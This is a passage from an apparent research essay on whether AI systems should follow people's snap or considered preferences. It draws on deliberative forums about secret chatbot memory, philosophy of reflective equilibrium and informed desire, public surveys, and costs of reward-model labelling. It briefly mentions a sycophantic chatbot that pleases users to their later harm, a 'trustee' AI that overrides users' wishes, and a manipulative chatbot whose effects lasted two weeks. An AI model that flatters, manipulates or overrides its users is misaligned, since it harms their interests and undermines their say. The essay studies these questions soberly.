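Participants rejected secret memory, the version that would have given companies the most freedom, so that result is hard to explain as flattery of the sponsor. But a sponsor can still choose which findings to stress. After the forum, 78.0% of Americans favoured memory that users can inspect and delete. In the same survey, 64.6% wanted chatbots to prioritise standardised replies that don't rely on user data. At least 42.6% favoured both (78.0 + 64.6 − 100 = 42.6). They may have wanted standard replies by default and memory as an option, but they rated each proposal separately and were not asked to choose. A company could quote the first figure to justify personalisation, and a privacy group could quote the second to oppose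 it.

The briefing can also influence opinion without anyone lying, because its writers choose which arguments to include and how vivid to make the examples. Everyone in a forum relies on the same material, so a slanted briefing would move participants in all four countries the same way. So although agreement between countries makes chance an unlikely explanation, it can't rule out a biased briefing.

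Independent vetting helps, but the vetters were not always independent of the rest of the event. In 2023, the committee that vetted the briefing also supplied many of the experts who answered questions. For the industry forum, the Collective Intelligence Project helped vet the briefing and had also advised the group of companies behind the forum, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Neither arrangement shows that the material was slanted.

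Participants generally thought well of the process. In the forum on AI glasses, 87% of Americans rated the event as valuable, though 20% agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. People may not notice a one-sided selection of arguments, so neither figure is strong evidence about whether the briefing was balanced. In a stronger test, similar to the one with opposing interviewers, two teams would each write a version of the briefing, and groups would be randomly assigned to one of them. If both versions moved opinion on secret memory by the same amount, the wording of the briefing would be unlikely to be the cause.

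### Do groups push people to extremes?

Researchers have long worried that discussion makes people more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that when like-minded people deliberate, they tend to end up further in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists call this group polarisation. In everyday use, polarisation means that a population splits into camps that are further apart. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers, about half of which reported more polarisation after deliberation and half less.

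The change on secret memory mostly doesn't fit Sunstein's pattern. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, participants started just above the midpoint and ended below it, so on average they moved against their initial leaning. In Germany, they started below the midpoint and moved further down, which does fit the pattern.

Group polarisation is a more plausible explanation for the rise in support for the strictest rule, which most people favoured from the start. The organisers assigned people to small groups at random, which normally ensures a mixture of opinions. But only 12% of American participants initially opposed the strictest rule, so a random group of eight had about a 36% chance of containing no opponents (0.88⁸ ≈ 0.36). In groups without opponents, the case against the rule had to come from the briefing or the experts. For the loosest rule, which 35.7% initially opposed, the chance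 of a group having no opponents was about 3%.

Goyal and colleagues examined whether views spread out or came together across 44 survey questions from the 2023 forum. They measured disagreement by the variance, which is larger when ratings are further from the average. Variance fell on 40 of the 44 questions among participants, by a median of 9.3%, compared with 5.8% among controls. In an earlier Meta forum on virtual reality, however, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions among participants but on only two among controls. The effect of deliberation on disagreement evidently varies.

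### Opinion mixing

The spread of opinion can stay the same while individuals trade places, so Goyal and colleagues also measured what they call opinion mixing. They took every possible pair of participants and checked whether the one who had given the higher rating before the forum still did so afterwards. The measure, Kendall's tau, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

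A lower τ means more mixing in the order of people's ratings. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate secret memory 2, 5 and 8. If they later rate it 4, 5 and 6, they have moved closer together but kept their order, so τ is 1. If they instead rate it 6, 4 and 8, Ana and Ben have changed places. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33.

In the 2023 forum, the median τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, and τ was lower for participants on 41 of the 44 questions. The difference is consistent but small. These medians mean that about 34% of pairs reversed their order among participants, compared with about 31% among controls. Most of these reversals would have happened without the forum, because people give different answers when asked twice.

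Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as a possible sign that participants engaged with the arguments and didn't just drift towards the average. Another possible explanation is that a tiring weekend made people's answers more random, but that would normally increase the variance, and in 2023 the variance fell further among participants than among controls.

Conformity is harder to rule out. If everyone drifted towards a single average, their order would stay the same, but participants met in small groups, and the forum comprised 792 of these discussions. If Ana's group liked secret memory and Ben's disliked it, each could conform to their own group, and the two could swap places in the ordering without an argument persuading either of them. Mixing across the whole forum is therefore compatible with both good reasoning and local peer pressure.

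Two of the researchers, Lodewijk Gelauff and Ashish Goel, also contributed to the original report on the forum, so their analysis isn't an outside evaluation. Meta has said it is supporting a group of independent researchers to study the forum data.

### Information, discussion or company

The comparison with the controls shows only the combined effect of the information, the discussion and the extra time. A developer would like to know which part matters, because sending people a briefing costs much less than organising hundreds of group discussions.

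Factual learning was modest. The share of American participants who could identify an accurate definition of how chatbots work rose from 29.5% before the 2023 forum to 37.3% after it. In Brazil the share fell slightly, from 38.2% to 36.5%, and Brazilians also learned less than participants in the other countries about what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate". Yet the forum had its largest effect on views about secret memory in Brazil. With only four countries, this is weak evidence that technical knowledge wasn't the main cause of the change in views.

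Another forum gives some evidence about the effect of discussion itself. In 2021, 617 people connected with 38 American colleges and universities deliberated on political, climate and economic reforms. Goyal and colleagues had language models score 6,232 of their statements from 0 to 2 by how far each supported the proposal. In groups where the average statement was half a point more supportive, participants' opinions of the proposal rose by about 0.8 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. Even people who had said nothing about a proposal tended to move with the rest of the group.

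That pattern makes it harder to treat the results as each person's own considered judgment, because the software assigned people to groups at random. But it doesn't prove that the discussion changed people's minds. The briefing may have persuaded some people before they spoke in favour of the proposal.

The link between what a group said and how its views shifted was stronger where speakers justified their views more. Introducing new ideas made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues conclude that organisers should focus more on encouraging people to give reasons than on encouraging them to share information. However, they measured justification by whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A moving story about a secret exposed on a family computer would score well, even if such cases are rare. The finding may therefore reflect the influence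 of anecdotes as much as the influence of reasons.

Hewitt and colleagues found that ordinary conversations with chatbots also tended to move opinion in the same direction as these polls, so the average change may not require a group. To separate the effects of the briefing and the discussion, the organisers could randomly assign people to answer the surveys only, to read the briefing as well, or to read it and then discuss it in a group. With about 400 people in each condition, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two conditions. The 2023 forum had more than enough participants for such a test, but everyone who attended took part in the full weekend.

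## Whether the considered answer is the better one

Before the October 2023 forum, more of the American participants favoured secret chatbot memory than opposed it. After the weekend, a majority opposed it. A developer who wants to respect these people's views has to pick one of the two answers, and the argument for picking the later one goes as follows:

1. An AI system should follow what people want.
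2. What people want is what they would endorse after thinking well.
3. Reflection prompts, delays and discussions make people think well.
4. So considered judgments should count for more than snap judgments.

The experiments give the most reason to doubt the third premise, but the first two also have problems.

### Should AI systems follow what people want?

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies a distinction from theories of political representation to AI. A delegate does what voters ask for, while a trustee does what she thinks is best for them. A chatbot that acts as a delegate may be sycophantic, encouraging beliefs and habits that please a user now but harm her later. One that acts as a trustee may override her wishes. Relying on considered judgments seems like a compromise between the two. The developer does what people say after they have thought about it, but still acts as a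 trustee in deciding how much thought is enough.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about how an AI system should behave, not as the final standard. If they were the final standard, a model that resisted a widespread prejudice would count as badly aligned. More reflection doesn't remove this problem. After a weekend of careful discussion, parents might agree that a chatbot should show them everything their teenage children have asked it, but the children would still have grounds for complaint.

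The premise is more plausible if it says only that people's wants count for something, but then it matters why they count. If people's answers are evidence about what is good for them, a developer should use whichever answer is more accurate. But accuracy isn't enough if people have a right to a say in the rules that affect them. Most users never attend a forum, and a company would owe them an explanation if it replaced their actual answer with the one they would supposedly give after a weekend of discussion.

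### Rawls on considered judgments

The second premise resembles reflective equilibrium, a method named by Rawls, who also proposed the veil of ignorance. A person starts with her moral judgments and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, until her principles and judgments agree.

For example, someone may think it is acceptable for a chatbot to remember a user's diabetes without telling the user, but not a user's affair. She tries the principle that a chatbot may use memories whenever this helps the user. But advice that took the affair into account might help too, so the principle permits what she rejected. She can accept secret memory of the affair or look for a better principle, such as one that requires the chatbot to tell users when it remembers anything they might want to hide.

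Rawls let only "considered judgments" into this process, and he used the term more narrowly than researchers who compare answers before and after an intervention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person making a considered judgment must be able to judge well (for example, by being reasonably well informed), be in a position to do so (not frightened or upset), and want to do so (with nothing to gain or lose from the answer).

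These conditions don't require a delay. A calm, well-informed person with no stake in the matter could meet them in five seconds. A Meta shareholder would still have a stake after studying the question all weekend. Requiring people to have no stake would also exclude most users if applied strictly, since nearly everyone who uses a chatbot gains or loses something from a rule about its memory.

Rawls also suggested discarding judgments that people make with hesitation. The kidney studies offer some support, since people's unusual answers tended to be slow, but discarding slow answers would also remove many informative answers to close cases. Critics object more generally that a person's hesitant judgments might be the ones that would correct the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint, uncertain pull towards equality,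 which he would have to disregard if he discarded his hesitant judgments.

The philosopher David Lewis would have included every opinion in reflection, firmly held or not, and Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, also argue against filtering judgments at the start. On their view, a developer has no reason to discard snap judgments, because they are part of the material for reflection. A person may return to a snap judgment after finding that no principle she can accept explains it away.

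### What a fully informed person would want

Rawls's method is for moral views. A related group of theories defines what is good for a person as what she would want if she knew more, because what she actually wants can rest on a mistake. For example, someone who reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water wants to drink it, but she wouldn't if she knew what it was.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person confronts the desire with relevant information, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable time. Brandt excluded rewards, artificially induced moods, evaluative language and the influence of anybody's prestige, so that only facts and logic could change the desire. As Sennett points out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, some compulsions persist however well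 a person knows the facts. An alcoholic who has lost his family and job, and fully understands why, may want to drink as much as before. Brandt accepted that a desire could count as rational just because a person had learned it too early and too firmly to lose it. By this standard, a user who can't stop talking to a companion chatbot, and knows how it harms her, may be getting what she rationally wants.

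Peter Railton's 1986 version appeals to what a fully informed self would want the actual, less informed self to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains this extra step with the example of a labourer whose informed self has learned to enjoy difficult mathematics. The informed self's desire to prove theorems tells us little about what would be good for the labourer, but his advice to the labourer might. The same step matters for chatbot memory. A user's fully informed self already knows what the chatbot has stored, so she doesn't need a notice about it, but she could still want her actual self to get one.

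Shemmer also points out that the informed self needs some standard for giving advice. An informed self might want her actual self to work hard so that she can enjoy imagining it. Requiring benevolence would rule this out, but benevolence means promoting someone's good, which the theory was supposed to define.

### Is there a single informed viewpoint?

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* argues that the whole approach is unworkable. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author sets out his objections. One is that a fully informed person's outlook would still change over time, so she would give different advice at different times, and picking one moment would be arbitrary. Another is that people can judge some lives only by living them, but living one may make a person unable to judge another fairly. She could in theory live each life in turn, losing her memory in between, and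 recover all the memories at the end, but she would then recall each life from an outlook she didn't have while living it.

Connie Rosati makes a similar objection, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing what kind of person to be. To appreciate both lives fully, their informed self would need a personality so changeable that they could no longer prefer one life to the other. Rosati also argues that people may not care what their informed selves want. A tactless person who lacks empathy won't necessarily be moved by an informed self who feels the embarrassment he causes.

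Chatbot memory illustrates the problem. After a year with a chatbot that remembers everything, one user may find it unbearable to start from scratch, while another who has kept her conversations private may find any memory intrusive. Each knows something about her own way of living that the other doesn't, so they might still disagree after learning all the facts about data storage.

Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, and that her objections apply only to theories that require complete information. A theory based on what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing would avoid them. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* similarly concludes that informed-preference theories are more plausible than their critics allow. These replies support the second premise but also weaken it, because if people can acquire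 only limited information, there may be several equally good informed answers, depending on what each person learned and in what order.

The post by crazy88 and a co-author suggests that an AI system that needs to find out what a person values could handle disagreement among her informed selves with a parliament, in which simulated versions of her vote and trade. The proposal comes from a debate about "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that an advanced AI should be guided by what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that this idea treats all moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think or impulses that people's better selves would reject. The forum results don't support the hope that information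 and time to think would end disagreement, since about a third of the American participants still favoured secret memory after a weekend with the same briefing.

The philosopher David Enoch raises a more basic objection by asking why anyone should idealise desires at all. People repair a watch because there is a correct time, whatever the watch shows. But if a person's desires are what make something good for her, there seems to be no independent standard by which better-informed desires could be more accurate. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* with the example of a careful ice cream tasting. Cleaning the palate between flavours gives people a more accurate idea of what each one is like without assuming that there is a correct favourite, since each person's favourite still depends on their own taste.

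Sobel's view gives developers a practical standard: an intervention improves an answer if it gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing.

### From ideal reflection to a two-minute prompt

By that standard, most reflection prompts do very little. A person who spends two minutes writing reasons may remember something relevant, but she won't learn how often a chatbot's secret memory exposes anyone. People would learn more from using each version of the chatbot for a month.

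A forum supplies information, but it also includes much of what Brandt wanted to exclude. Experts have prestige, and other members of the group praise and condemn the options. Someone writing alone in response to a prompt avoids these influences but gets no new facts. None of the experiments comes close to giving people complete information without exposing them to social pressure.

It may seem that even a little reflection must bring people closer to the answer they would reach with unlimited time. It might, but the gain can be tiny. Suppose nine equally important considerations bear on the memory rule, and five of them favour notice. Full reflection then supports notice. A person who thinks of only one consideration, at random, reaches that answer 5/9 ≈ 56% of the time. If a prompt makes her think of three, there are 84 possible sets of three. In 40 of them two considerations favour notice,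 and in 10 all three do, so her chance is

(40 + 10) / 84 ≈ 60%

Thinking of three times as many considerations would raise her chance of matching the fully reflective answer by only four percentage points. If seven of the nine considerations favoured notice, the same prompt would raise her chance from 78% to 92%. Brief reflection therefore helps more when the considerations mostly point one way than on the close questions that developers find hardest.

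Even this calculation is too favorable to reflection, because people don't think of considerations at random. The same easy reason may occur to everyone, or an interviewer may steer people by choosing which cases to raise. Reflection also did not remove order and framing effects, even among philosophers. *The Long (Self-)Correction* rejects the assumption that the main thing people lack is time to think. If the problem is how they reason, more time won't fix it.

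The third premise is therefore too strong. Some interventions give some people relevant information or make them notice an inconsistency, but developers have to check whether this happened rather than assume it did because someone spent longer on the question.

### The case for the first answer

Railton, whose theory of the good relies on a fully informed self, has also defended quick intuitions. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) challenges the view that moral intuitions are automatic reactions, citing neuroscience research that describes the emotional system as a flexible way of learning. Blumenthal-Barby (*In Defense of Intuition*) reports that Railton also gave a lecture in 2016 against the growing distrust of intuition in the social sciences. On this view, a nurse who has often seen relatives pick up a patient's phone may feel uneasy about secret memory before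 she can say why, because of what she has learned from those experiences.

Greene (2017) replies to Railton's criticism of his dual-process theory. He accepts that people learn their intuitions but argues that some of them, including those they experience as the voice of duty, may just reflect the limits of this kind of learning. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that someone who relies on an intuition in an argument still has to show that it is trustworthy, even if a sophisticated learning process produced it.

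The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offered a way to tell when a considered answer is better than an intuitive one. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition, and Klein for studying experts such as firefighters, whose quick decisions were often good. In a 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The situation must be regular enough for its visible features to predict what will happen, and the person must have learned those regularities through long practice with clear feedback. Confidence is not enough, because people can feel just as confident when neither condition holds.

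These conditions suggest that snap judgments about chatbots deserve more trust on some questions than on others. Most adults have spent years comforting people and seeing how they react, so a rater's first impression that a reply to a grieving user is cold may be worth keeping, even if she can't explain it. Few people have had similar practice with rules for chatbot memory. A rater also seldom learns what happened after a user followed a chatbot's advice, so judging thousands of replies doesn't necessarily train her intuition.

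Haidt's view of moral reasoning suggests a different defence of the first answer. If he is right, a considered judgment is often just a snap judgment with better arguments, and deserves no extra weight. Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions reflection and moral agency*, agrees that philosophers have overemphasised rational reflection, but still defends a role for it.

Minozzi and Neblo (2025) criticise Haidt's further claim that people evolved the ability to reason as a tool of rhetoric, and that this origin determines how they use it in ethics and politics today. They argue that it is often unclear what being accurate would mean on such questions, which makes it too easy to claim that people reason only to win. There is no known correct answer to check views on the memory rule against, for example, so a supporter's arguments can't be dismissed as rationalisation just because she still supports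 the rule after reflection. Haidt also accepts that people change their minds, but he gives other people's arguments a larger role in this than private reflection. That would fit the finding that a forum changed views on secret memory, while instructions to think carefully have done little in other settings.

In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described a case in which reflection makes a person's answer worse. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery, but he has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. When he thinks about what he is doing, his conscience tells him to turn Jim in. He sets out to do it, but his sympathy for Jim stops him, and he lies to the men hunting for runaways. His sympathy is better than his principle, and reasoning more carefully from that principle would only have made him more determined to betray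 Jim.

Bennett recommends using sympathy to test principles, but he doesn't conclude that it should always override them, since people can feel sympathy for too few people or for the wrong ones. Someone who recoils from secret memory but then reasons that users accepted the terms of service should ask whether that principle leaves something out. In the Meta forum, though, the more permissive answer came first and the objections came later, so Bennett's argument is not a general reason to prefer snap judgments.

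### When the question creates the preference

All these arguments depend on one answer being closer to what the person really wants, which may not be the case if people form their preferences while answering.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that asking people for their preferences is itself an intervention. Among the evidence they review is the finding that people's answers depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Making a choice can also change what people want afterwards, especially when their initial preference was weak. If a survey asks about secret memory before and after a reflection prompt, the first question may therefore affect people's opinions.

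They also argue that preferences come in layers, from short-term wants to goals, commitments and abstract values. Suppose someone says yes to secret memory because she hates repeating herself, then says no after thinking about privacy. Her first answer wasn't necessarily wrong. She may have expressed two preferences of her own, first a short-term want and then a value.

If neither answer is the true one, a developer has to choose between ways of asking without knowing which is more accurate. Kanwal and Tran would judge how AI systems influence preferences partly by whether people's values stay coherent, rest on good evidence and are protected from manipulation. They also want people to endorse their own values on reflection, so they too need an account of what good reflection is.

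Correcting people's answers for errors of judgment assumes that they have "true" values behind those answers, and Conitzer and colleagues ask whether such values exist. A correction might remove useful information, and a developer could abuse it to get rid of inconvenient feedback. For example, a company that wanted secret memory could call every objection a snap judgment, add a prompt about the convenience of memory, and report only the second answers.

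However, people don't make up every preference on the spot. In the kidney studies, they hardly ever changed their answers on pairs that nearly everyone judged the same way. How much people construct an answer on the spot probably varies with the question, and retests can give some indication of this.

### What people say they want

One could also ask people whether an AI system should follow their present views or the ones they would reach after long thought. Marius Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe and Beth Barnes ran three surveys on related questions.

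In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked about 1,000 Americans to rate seven methods of settling moral disagreements in social policy, including democracy, expert debate and "thinking for a long time". The sample was not nationally representative. On average, people agreed that each method would lead to good policy. They agreed more when they imagined a future society of highly intelligent, well-meaning people, and less when told that the method would reach the opposite of their own view on abortion. Even then, they still agreed on average for all but one method, which was getting friends and family to agree.

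This support for reflection may not be as strong as it looks, because some people may approve of long reflection because they expect it to prove them right. Respondents expected every method to produce results a bit closer to their own views. The more they expected this, the more they approved of the method, although the correlations were all below 0.5. Over 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief within ten years. The researchers also warn that survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

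The workshop paper *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* takes the results as evidence that people may support aligning AI systems with a reflection procedure instead of individual beliefs. But the first survey didn't ask about AI. When Hobbhahn and Landgrebe repeated it later in 2022 with benevolent AIs making the decisions instead of benevolent humans, agreement fell sharply.

A third survey, published in March 2023, asked another 1,000 Americans what instructions a highly capable AI should follow as a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot. *Aligned with who*, a forum post about the results, gives this ranking:

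| Place | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Think about many outcomes and take the action that the AI believes is best for society |
| 2 (about equal) | Ask a wide range of people what they prefer |
| 2 (about equal) | Do what the AI believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think |
| 4 | Follow the values of the people using the AI |
| 5 | Follow whatever instructions the company chooses |

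The comparison most relevant to the second premise is between users' values and what they would do after long thought. The reflective option did better than users' values, but no better than asking many people. The top option also offers the best result for society, which few people would oppose, whatever they think of reflection.

*Aligned with who* also finds the ranking hard to reconcile with the earlier distrust of AI decision-makers, since the top instruction leaves the most to the AI's judgment. It suggests that the difference may be noise, or that people dislike a world in which AIs make all the decisions more than they dislike a single AI with wide discretion.

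These results give little support to reflection prompts. The survey described "a very long time to think", with an AI predicting the outcome, and people could approve of that without wanting a developer to prefer the answers they give after two minutes of reflection. Respondents also answered before ChatGPT was released, when few of them had used a system like it. Their support for long reflection was also given in an ordinary online survey, so it is closer to a snap judgment than a considered one.

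### Testing a changed answer

A developer doesn't have to settle these disputes before examining a particular change in someone's answer. Suppose a woman accepts secret memory at first, then rejects it after reading a reflection prompt. Four tests can help the developer decide whether to rely on her second answer, and her first answer should also have to pass any that apply to it.

The developer can ask her again a week later, without the prompt. To see how much a retest adds, imagine 100 people who usually accept secret memory, ten of whom the prompt has turned into people who usually reject it. Everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the lowest average in the kidney studies. After the prompt, about 8.6 of the ten real converts reject secret memory, but so do about 12.6 of the other 90 by chance. The share of rejections that reflect a real change is

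8.6 / (8.6 + 12.6) ≈ 41%

If the developer counts only people who reject the rule again a week later, about 7.4 real converts and 1.8 others remain, and the share of real converts rises to 81%. This assumes that people don't just repeat an answer they remember. A retest also can't show that someone changed their mind for a good reason, since the effects of a manipulative chatbot lasted two weeks in Teng and colleagues' experiment.

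A second test is whether new information explains the change. If she says she hadn't thought of families sharing a computer, the developer can ask whether she would accept secret memory on a device that only one person uses. A yes would suggest that the new fact mattered. Her explanation isn't enough by itself, because people can invent reasons for choices they never made. The developer can also tell another group only that fact and see whether their answers change in the same way.

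A change can fail this test and still be reasonable. The person may have noticed that two of her principles conflict, or decided that privacy matters more to her than she had thought. Some moral views also don't depend on the facts a researcher picks. In the first survey by Hobbhahn and Landgrebe, most people who didn't think early abortion was immoral said they wouldn't change their minds even with strong evidence that the fetus was conscious. Passing the test isn't conclusive either, because a true fact can mislead if the developer leaves out others.

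The developer can also check whether the new answer depends on the wording of the prompt. One group could read "Think about what might go wrong", another "Think about what users would gain", and a third a neutral version. Each person can reflect on a question for the first time only once, so this test compares groups and can't show whether the wording affected any one person's answer. Similar results in all three groups would make it unlikely that the wording produced the change, but the prompts could share a bias, for instance if none of them mentions advertising. If the results differ, people may still have a stable view that depends on conditions, and each prompt may have made them think of a different condition.

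Finally, the developer can show the woman both answers, with her reasons, and ask which one should count. To keep her from choosing the later answer just because it is later, the developer could wait a few weeks, put the answers in random order and leave out the dates. This is a practical version of Rosati's demand that a person should care about what her better-informed self wants.

A person choosing between her original answer and her considered one has already been through the reflection. Shemmer describes an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. Afterward, he would want his earlier self to convert too, although his earlier self would have no good reason to agree. A person's preference for her considered answer may likewise come from the change she is supposed to be judging.

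Her endorsement also cannot show that the answer is morally right. In the novel, Huck still believes he did wrong by protecting Jim. If someone had shown him both answers and asked which one should count, he might well have chosen to turn Jim in.

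## Which answers should train a system and which should constrain it

A developer who has found that reflection changes people's answers still has to decide how to use them. Answers can train a system by showing a reward model which replies should score higher. They can also constrain it by becoming a rule that applies however highly a reply scores. Either use could draw on snap or considered answers, which leaves four main policies:

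| Policy | Training | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Snap throughout | Snap answers | Snap answers |
| Considered throughout | Considered answers | Considered answers |
| Split | Snap judgments of cases | Considered judgments of rules |
| Flagging | Snap answers, checked against a sample of considered ones | Both kinds of answer; if they disagree, ask again or let users choose |

### Mixing the two kinds of label

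Return to the user with diabetes who wants a dinner recipe. Reply A silently leaves out the sugar. Reply B gives the same recipe but tells the user that it draws on an earlier conversation. At first, 60% of raters prefer A, perhaps because it is shorter. After a reflection prompt, only 45% do. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A:

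snap: ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41
considered: ln(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ −0.20

The preference reverses on reflection. Training on snap labels would teach the chatbot to use its memory silently, while training on considered labels would teach it, about half as strongly, to tell the user when it uses its memory.

A developer who adds a reflection prompt halfway through a project will have both kinds of label and may pool them. If w is the share of labels given after reflection, the share of pooled labels for A is 0.60 − 0.15w, which falls below half only when w is greater than two thirds.

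| Considered labels | Share choosing A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 |
| Half | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 0 |
| Four fifths | 48% | −0.08 |
| All | 45% | −0.20 |

A developer with 10,000 snap labels would therefore need more than 20,000 considered ones to change which reply the reward model scores higher. If she had only 1,000, each would have to count more than 20 times as much as a snap label. If considered labels made up exactly two thirds of the total weight, the reward model would score the replies equally, even though people were not evenly divided before or after reflection. It is safer to keep the two sets apart, fit a reward model to each and see where their rankings differ.

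### What a considered answer costs

Suppose a snap label takes 20 seconds and a considered one takes 10 minutes, about as long as the chatbot conversations in Hewitt and colleagues' study. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports minimum pay of $15.50 an hour for raters. At that rate, a snap label costs about 9 cents and a considered one about $2.58.

Whether a considered label is worth 30 times as much as a snap label depends on how much reflection changes people's answers. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people would prefer reply A after reflecting. For $258, she can buy either 3,000 snap labels or 100 considered ones. The estimate from the considered labels will typically be about 5 percentage points off, because 100 is a small sample. The snap labels measure first reactions to within about 1 point, but if reflection lowers support by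 15 points, their estimate will be 15 points off however many she buys. If reflection changes support by only 3 points, which is about the size of Rehren's pooled effect for moral dilemmas, the snap labels give the more accurate estimate.

A larger project might need 100,000 comparisons for training and 400 answers on each of 20 rules. The next table shows the cost in raters' pay. The flagging estimate assumes that the developer also collects considered labels equal in number to 5% of the comparisons and asks about the rules both ways.

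| Policy | Comparisons | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap throughout | $8,600 | $700 | $9,300 |
| Considered throughout | $258,300 | $20,700 | $279,000 |
| Split | $8,600 | $20,700 | $29,300 |
| Flagging | $21,500 | $21,400 | $42,900 |

These figures exclude the costs of recruitment, software and quality checks. A forum with experts and group discussions would cost far more per person than a 10-minute prompt.

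### Arguments for and against the four policies

Using snap answers for both training and constraints costs little and lets almost anyone take part, including people who couldn't give up a weekend. It would often give the right result, since opinions on most proposals in Meta's 2023 forum hardly moved. But it would have failed on the memory rule, where a developer using Americans' first answers would have allowed secret memory. If her raters also preferred replies like A, her training data would have matched the rule, and she would have had no sign of the problem.

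If she used considered answers throughout, she could catch such reversals in both places. She would also have a better reply to a user who complained that nobody had thought about shared computers. But one considered comparison costs as much as 30 snap ones, and a reward model needs examples from many subjects. Slower answers aren't always better, since asking for reasons can distort a choice. People with little free time or patience will also drop out more often, so the answers may represent fewer kinds of people.

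The split policy spends the extra time on rules, because a few thousand careful answers can set rules for millions of conversations. It still uses quick comparisons to capture qualities such as warmth, which people recognise but struggle to put into words. This is probably the best use of a limited budget, but it creates a conflict between the reward model and the rules. In the recipe example, the reward model would score reply A higher even though the rule forbids it.

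Writing the rule down doesn't settle that conflict, because developers rely largely on training to make a model follow its rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match its Model Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it. Developers could remove comparisons in which the winning reply breaks a rule. They could also enforce some rules outside the model, for example with software that keeps the memory feature off until the user has seen a notice.

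It also matters whose considered judgments become rules. OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, and that real consensus is often possible when they force themselves to write down the trade-offs precisely. A company follows the split policy even if it gives its employees time to do this and asks the public only for quick reactions to replies. The resulting rules may be good, but they are its employees' considered judgments, and the company can't claim that the public wrote them.

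Flagging uses considered answers to find where snap answers can't be trusted. In the project above, the 5,000 considered labels could cover 50 kinds of comparison, 100 for each. That would give the developer about an 84% chance of detecting a 15-point shift in any one kind. She should expect two or three false alarms among the 50, so she would have to confirm each result with new raters before acting on it.

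She should flag questions on which groups disagree, not individuals who change their answers. Many people contradict themselves even without being prompted to reflect, so asking them all to reconsider would waste much of the budget on random inconsistency.

Asking again also gives a company an excuse to keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. The company could prevent this by publishing in advance how many times it will ask and what it will do if the answers still disagree.

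Letting users choose respects their different preferences, but it can't resolve every disagreement. Users could choose how often they want a reminder, but they couldn't knowingly choose secret memory through a setting, because the setting would reveal that the chatbot has a memory. They also shouldn't be able to choose for other people, and on a shared computer one person's setting can expose another's secrets.

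### Why written rules are not enough

People may know what they want and still be bad at putting it into a rule. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this by having 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Participants could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the page. They then made 13 new choices, which the researchers used to test two versions of the agent, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. One version received only the person's earlier choices and the other only the written instructions.

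| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The difference between choices and written instructions was statistically significant but small, at about 0.4 of a question out of 13. Two choices from the harder lotteries, or from those designed to reveal inconsistencies, were enough to match the written instructions. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. People were also poor judges of which worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56% gave the agent the more accurate kind of information, which was not significantly better than guessing.

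Participants' instructions seem to have done worse because they left things out. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's versions. A developer could have a model draft a rule from a person's case judgments, then ask the person to correct it. But the quality of the draft matters. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's own.

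Choosing between lotteries has little in common with deciding what a chatbot may remember. The test also favoured choices by design, because the researchers judged both versions of the agent by how well they predicted more choices of the same kind. An agent that copied a person's mistakes would therefore score well. Some people, for instance, prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Under the standard theory of rational choice, these preferences are inconsistent, because the second pair of options is the same as the first with both chances divided by four.

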